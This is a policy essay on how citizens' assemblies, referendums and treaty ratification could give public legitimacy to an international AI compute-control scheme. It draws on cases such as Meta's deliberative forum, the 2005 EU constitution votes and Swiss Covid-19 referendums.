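The lottery shields an assembly's members from lobbyists, but it does not protect the organisers, who normally choose the question, approve the speakers and pay the bills. If the question is how keyholders should be appointed, the members may never discuss whether keyholders are a good idea. The choice of speakers matters at least as much. The persuasion experiments found that people change their views most when they hear a lot of factual claims, and members spend whole days listening to facts that somebody else has selected. Many of the best-informed speakers on AI work for the companies that would need permission.

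AI companies have already run public consultations. In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave, and nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. The questions it suggested, such as when a chatbot should criticise public figures, were about how models behave and not about whether the company should train larger ones. OpenAI said that the first experiments were not meant to be binding. In early 2024 it announced a team to build on the results, but no outsider could require it to adopt any of them.

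Meta's deliberation was of higher quality. In October 2023 it brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States online to discuss how chatbots should treat their users. Researchers at Stanford University ran the discussions, and an outside advisory group reviewed the briefing papers. This separate oversight helps protect against slanted evidence, and it made participants more likely to hear both sides than in a meeting Meta ran alone. But Meta chose the topic and was free to decide what to do with the answers.

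Under a 2009 rule, Facebook (now Meta) let users vote on any proposed policy change that attracted more than 7,000 comments, and the result would bind the company if more than 30% of active users took part. In late 2012 the company proposed to abolish these votes and change how it shared data with services such as Instagram. Users had a week to vote. About 669,000 did, and 88% of them voted against the proposal. But Facebook had a billion users, so the result would have been binding only if around 300 million had voted. The company went ahead with the changes.

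A turnout rule can stop a small, angry minority from deciding for everyone, which is a reasonable aim. But here the company set the quorum at 300 million voters, ran the vote and wanted a particular result. Anyone who promises a binding vote on AI should therefore have to show that a comparable vote has reached the required quorum before.

The German-speaking region of Belgium has built the most complete protection against an organiser controlling a citizens' assembly. Since 2019 it has had a permanent citizens' council of 24 people, drawn by lottery from former assembly members. The council chooses the topics for new assemblies and follows up on their recommendations. The regional parliament can reject a recommendation, but it has to discuss each one and give reasons for any rejection.

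It is hard to tell how well this would withstand pressure. The region has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants, and its assemblies have dealt with subjects such as care and education, where no company had tens of billions of dollars at stake. An AI assembly on the same model would also need a budget that the government could not cut while it was working, and the right to call witnesses whom neither the government nor the companies had suggested.

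## Approval across many countries and at the speed of AI

The citizens' council in German-speaking Belgium deals with one parliament, which has to respond to it. A compute control scheme would cover many countries, and no electorate, legislature or council spans them all. An elected world parliament would come closest, but *The Global Climate Assembly*, a book chapter on democratic options for climate policy, notes that China and other countries without competitive national elections might see one as a threat to their sovereignty. Voters everywhere would also be very distant from their representatives.

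Countries will have to approve an AI governance scheme separately, because a worldwide vote would not bind a country that rejected it. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a scheme could win about 96% of the vote with every American opposed, and it would then have no legal force over a data centre in Virginia.

### Ten approvals

Suppose a treaty needs ten countries to ratify it, each has a 90% chance of doing so, and no country's decision affects another's. The chance that all ten ratify is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. For the treaty to have a 90% chance, each country would need about a 99% chance of ratifying.

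This result depends heavily on the assumption that the decisions are independent. If the ten governments always moved together, the chance that all ten ratify would be 90%. If exactly one always failed, with each equally likely to be the one, the chance would be zero. Real countries influence each other, because an early ratification reassures hesitant governments and an early rejection encourages opponents elsewhere.

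Negotiators can improve the odds by requiring fewer ratifications. If any eight of the ten are enough, the chance rises to 93%. If the eight must include the United States and China, it is 78%. The two-government version of MIRI's agreement would have an 81% chance on the same assumptions, because no other country has to ratify it. Most of the remaining risk therefore comes from the countries that a compute treaty cannot do without, and requiring fewer ratifications does not reduce that risk.

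### The treaty that came back

On 29 October 2004 the EU's 25 members signed a treaty that would have replaced their existing treaties with a single constitution. Every member had to ratify it. Fifteen chose to do so through parliament, and ten, including France, planned referendums. President Jacques Chirac could have used parliament, but he reportedly expected a referendum to be an easy win that would make him look like a statesman and divide the opposition Socialists (Ruiz, Linsi and Jaupart, 2023, *Voter Disenchantment in the Aftermath of the 2005 EU Constitutional Referendum*). The yes side led early polls by up to 20 points.

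In February 2005, more than 80% of Spanish voters approved the EU's Constitutional Treaty. On 29 May, 54.7% of French voters rejected it (Ivaldi 2006), and three days later so did 61.5% of Dutch voters. The member states had made almost no plans for a rejection. A declaration attached to the treaty said only that leaders would discuss the matter if, after two years, four fifths of the members had ratified and others were having difficulty.

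After a pause, governments dropped the flag, the anthem and the single text, and put most of the remaining content into the Lisbon treaty. Nicolas Sarkozy had promised during his 2007 presidential campaign to use parliament, and both French chambers approved the treaty in February 2008. The Dutch parliament also approved it that year. Neither country held a second referendum, and only Ireland put Lisbon to its voters.

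Many French people have not forgiven this. Chirac had told the nation he took note of its "sovereign decision", and in a *Spectator* column Mortimer complains that the establishment then ignored it. Ruiz and colleagues studied election results in more than 30,000 French municipalities and found that those with a higher share of no votes in 2005 later had lower turnout, more blank votes and larger gains for anti-system parties, even after adjusting for many local characteristics. The effects on turnout and blank votes faded over the following decade. However, the study cannot fully separate anger at being bypassed from the discontent that produced the no vote, and two of its six elections took place in 2007, before parliament gave its approval.

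*France and « Europe » 20 years after the « no »*, by the French think tank Terra Nova, rejects the charge that the Lisbon Treaty was a "denial of democracy". By January 2007, 18 countries had approved the EU constitution and two had refused it, and Terra Nova sees no reason why the two should have decided for everybody. It also notes that 52% of French no voters told pollsters they had decided mainly on national issues. But it is hard to discount their votes for that reason without also discounting many yes votes in other referendums. In an Ipsos poll reported in the Robert Schuman Foundation's *29th may 2005 a devastated landscape*, 39% of no voters thought that rejection would allow a better constitution to be negotiated. The treaty was renegotiated, but they were not asked to vote on whether the new one was better.

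A compute treaty could avoid some of this if governments agreed before the first vote on what would happen if a country voted no. For example, a country whose voters refused might stay out while the others went ahead, with published terms governing its data centres and chip purchases. This works for a country like the Netherlands, but the scheme might not survive a refusal by American voters or senators.

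### Governments that cannot be voted out

China's government can ratify a treaty without winning a contested vote, and its citizens could not campaign freely against one. Chinese ratification would therefore give other publics very little evidence of what Chinese people want, though it would show that the leadership saw some advantage in the scheme or at least expected to tolerate it.

How a state approves a treaty hardly affects whether the treaty binds it under international law. China has been a full member of the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997 on the same terms as everyone else. For an American deciding how to vote, whether inspectors could detect a hidden training run in China matters more than how China's legislature voted. Chinese leaders could later abandon the scheme without anyone else's approval, but so could an American president, as the withdrawals of January 2026 showed.

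There is a stronger objection to giving such a government a say over other people's training runs. Under the hypothetical scheme, a Chinese keyholder would need two others to block a run and four others to approve one. Some voters would find that protection enough, and others would refuse to share any authority with Beijing. That disagreement would be far more likely to decide a referendum campaign than the choice of threshold.

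### A lottery for the world

Drawing lots can at least include people who have no free vote. In 2021 a group of civil society organisations ran the Global Assembly, the first citizens' assembly to cover the whole world, on the climate and ecological crisis. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) describes the draw. An algorithm picked 100 points on the map, weighted by population. A local organisation near each point recruited a handful of candidates, and a second lottery chose one member for each point from the 675 candidates.

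The members came from 49 countries. China and India had 18 each, the United States had five, and no Pacific island country had any. Recruiters in authoritarian states found it hard to approach strangers about an online political event, and outsiders would have had trouble judging how freely members from those states could speak. Several recruiters elsewhere chose people they knew.

The members spent 68 hours together online over 11 weeks. On 1 November they presented an interim declaration to COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow, where governments had settled most of their positions long before. Neither the conference nor any government formally endorsed it. According to *Analysing the Global Assembly’s influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025), this was partly because the organisers wanted to be independent of governments and so did not seek the UN climate body's formal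 endorsement. No institution had promised to respond. The organisers also decided not to steer members towards coal, which they expected to be a major topic in Glasgow. Before the assembly, about 70% of its members thought it would make a considerable difference. After the conference, only slightly more than half did.

Landemore and Tang's proposed assembly, independent of companies and governments, would face the same difficulty. The more independent it is, the more easily a compute agency could ignore its recommendations. The agency's founding treaty could address this by requiring the agency to publish an answer to each recommendation, while leaving someone else to run and pay for the assembly.

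### What the citizens' track asked for

*Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens' Assembly*, a 2024 article by Landemore and Rich Wilson for Democracy Without Borders, described plans to launch a standing global assembly at a UN summit that September, with AI as an obvious subject. The summit's agreement did not create one, but it called for a regular UN dialogue on AI governance, and the campaign for a citizens' track formed around that dialogue.

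Davies (2026) set out the campaign's requests before the first meeting in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The campaign asked the UN to have its scientific panel on AI examine public attitudes, and to invite assemblies around the world to report to the 2027 dialogue. It also asked that people affected by AI help check whether commitments are kept, and that future dialogues include "docking points" for a transnational assembly, such as a chance to shape the agenda beforehand and time in the main programme.

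Delegations from 163 countries attended the dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Connected by Data (2026) helped to organise the campaign's launch event at the Geneva Graduate Institute. The campaign also held a session at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, on 8 July, the day after the dialogue ended (Global Network Initiative, *Governing AI Together*, 2026). The abstract of the co-chairs' summary in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement, which include human rights and wider international cooperation but not citizens' assemblies.

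On 31 July the Citizens' Track on AI was still publishing recommendations for the next dialogue, due in New York in May 2027. So far it has gained a room and an audience but no formal role. Even with a full role, its assemblies would only be advising a forum that has no power to license anything.

### How fast the number moves

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability, so the requirement halves about every seven and a half months. If a threshold stays fixed during an approval procedure, after seven and a half months it will let through models as capable as those that needed about twice the threshold's computation when it was set, and after 25 months, about ten times.

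| Procedure | Time taken | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Global Assembly, from choosing locations to final declaration | About 5 months | 1.6 times |
| Swiss Covid-19 law, from parliament's approval to the first popular vote | Under 9 months | 2.2 times |
| Irish abortion reform, from the assembly's first session on it to the referendum | 18 months | 5 times |
| Adding new nerve agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists | 20 months | 6 times |
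| EU constitution, from signature to Lisbon taking effect | 61 months | About 270 times |

The Council of Europe's AI convention is still not in force after 27 months, and a number written into its text would already be off by a factor of 12. Referendums, treaty ratification and citizens' assemblies can only decide who sets such a number and within what limits.

Alternatively, the public could approve a schedule, such as a threshold that automatically falls by two thirds every year. Officials would need no discretion as long as the forecast was right. But if the computation needed for a given capability actually halved each year, the schedule would be about five times too strict after four years. If it fell fourfold each year, the schedule would be about three times too lax by then. In either case, somebody would again need the power to correct it.

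### Annexes and provisional application

Treaty writers usually put details that may change in a technical annex, which members can revise without ratifying the whole treaty again. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* lets its yearly conference revise annexes on the Executive Council's recommendation, while a change to a treaty article needs every member's acceptance. If the Council recommends the change, silence counts as acceptance after 90 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has an easier procedure for technical changes, and an AI treaty could add similar wording, according to the draft's notes. That procedure took about 20 months for the nerve agents in the table. Three governments proposed adding them in October 2018, after the poisoning in Salisbury, England, that March, and the change took effect in June 2020.

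The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer lets two thirds of its members tighten the limits on a chemical it already controls. The decision binds all members within about six months, including those who voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A compute treaty could copy this distinction by treating a lower compute threshold as a tightening and any control of research as an amendment.

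States can also begin applying a treaty before ratification is complete. Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, they may agree to apply all or part of it provisionally until it enters into force. A state can normally stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to join. Syria agreed to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally in September 2013, a month before it formally became a member, so that inspectors could begin work. States applied the GATT, then the world's main trade agreement, provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

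Provisional application of a treaty can last a long time, as it did with the GATT, and it can also create heavy obligations. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators held that Russia was still bound because it had applied the treaty provisionally, and ordered it to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. In April 2016, 61% of Dutch voters rejected an EU agreement with Ukraine in an advisory referendum, when much of the agreement was already operating. The Dutch government obtained a statement from other EU leaders about what the agreement did not promise, and ratified it the next year. When a referendum is held after an agreement has begun operating, voters may reasonably suspect that their answer no longer matters.

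### Switzerland acts first and votes later

In Switzerland, parliament can put an urgent law into force immediately if a majority of all the members of each chamber agree, but the law must be temporary. If opponents collect 50,000 signatures, the law lapses one year after parliament passed it unless voters have approved it by then. Parliament cannot renew a law that voters have rejected.

The Swiss government responded to the first months of the pandemic with emergency orders, which parliament gave a basis in statute with the Covid-19 Act of September 2020. Opponents forced three referendums on the act and its later amendments.

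| Date | What voters decided | Yes | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2021 | The original act | 60.2% | 59.7% |
| 28 November 2021 | Changes including the certificate for people who were vaccinated, recovered or tested | 62.0% | 65.7% |
| 18 June 2023 | Extending some of the powers to June 2024 | 61.9% | 42.5% |

If voters had rejected the act in June 2021, it would have ended that September. The government could not protect the act by postponing the vote, as Irish ministers have done with the patent court, because a delay would also have ended it.

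The method is riskier than the three victories suggest. The act paid for aid to businesses and workers, while the power to close shops and restaurants rested mostly on an older epidemics law, so even people who hated the closures had a good reason to vote yes. A compute control scheme would hand out no money. The no vote also stayed between 38% and 40%, so the votes do not seem to have won over many opponents, though they did give opponents a lawful way to end the measures.

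### The seven keyholders on trial

The invented scheme could combine these methods. In the first six months, a citizens' assembly in each of the seven member countries would recommend limits. The assemblies might agree that keyholders could control only training runs, could not lower the threshold below a tenth of its starting level without a new vote, and must publish reasons for each refusal. In the next six months, the legislatures would turn the limits into law, and the governments would sign the treaty and apply it provisionally. After a two-year trial, each country would vote on whether to stay.

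The timing is tight but possible. If the yearly fall were threefold, the keyholders would need to cut the threshold to a ninth of its original level during the trial, just within their limit. If it were fourfold, they would reach that limit after 20 months and have to hold the vote early or let the threshold become outdated.

Voting after a trial has a clear advantage over voting before it, because the public could judge the keyholders by their actual decisions. But it only delays the problem of ten approvals. If each of the seven countries has a 90% chance of voting to stay, the chance that all of them stay is only 48%. The chance that at least five stay is 97%, but if only five remain, a rule requiring five signatures gives every keyholder a veto. The treaty would have to lower the required number as members leave, for instance to four of five, and voters would have to be told this in advance.

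Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Voters would struggle to credit the keyholders for disasters that had not happened, and companies the keyholders had refused would campaign against them. A developer that expected voters to reject the scheme could wait until after the vote. Opponents would complain that a scheme already in operation had an unfair advantage, and the experiments on status quo bias suggest they would be partly right. The seven assemblies also might not agree on common limits.

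The United States has no national referendum, so it could follow the last step only by amending its constitution or holding a purely advisory vote. Congress could schedule its own vote instead, but the Swiss default would then be dangerous, because a law that lapses unless Congress renews it can end through a tied Senate vote, as the First Bank of the United States did. Letting the law continue by default would be safer but would make the review much weaker.

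Either way, wrongly ending the scheme would be harder to correct than wrongly keeping it. If voters wrongly keep it, a delayed training run can still go ahead later. If they wrongly end it, every run that the keyholders had refused could start the next morning, and a later vote could not undo models already trained and copied. A country that wanted the Swiss rule could reduce this risk by keeping existing refusals in force for, say, six months after a no vote, though the winning side would then have to wait for the result to take full effect.
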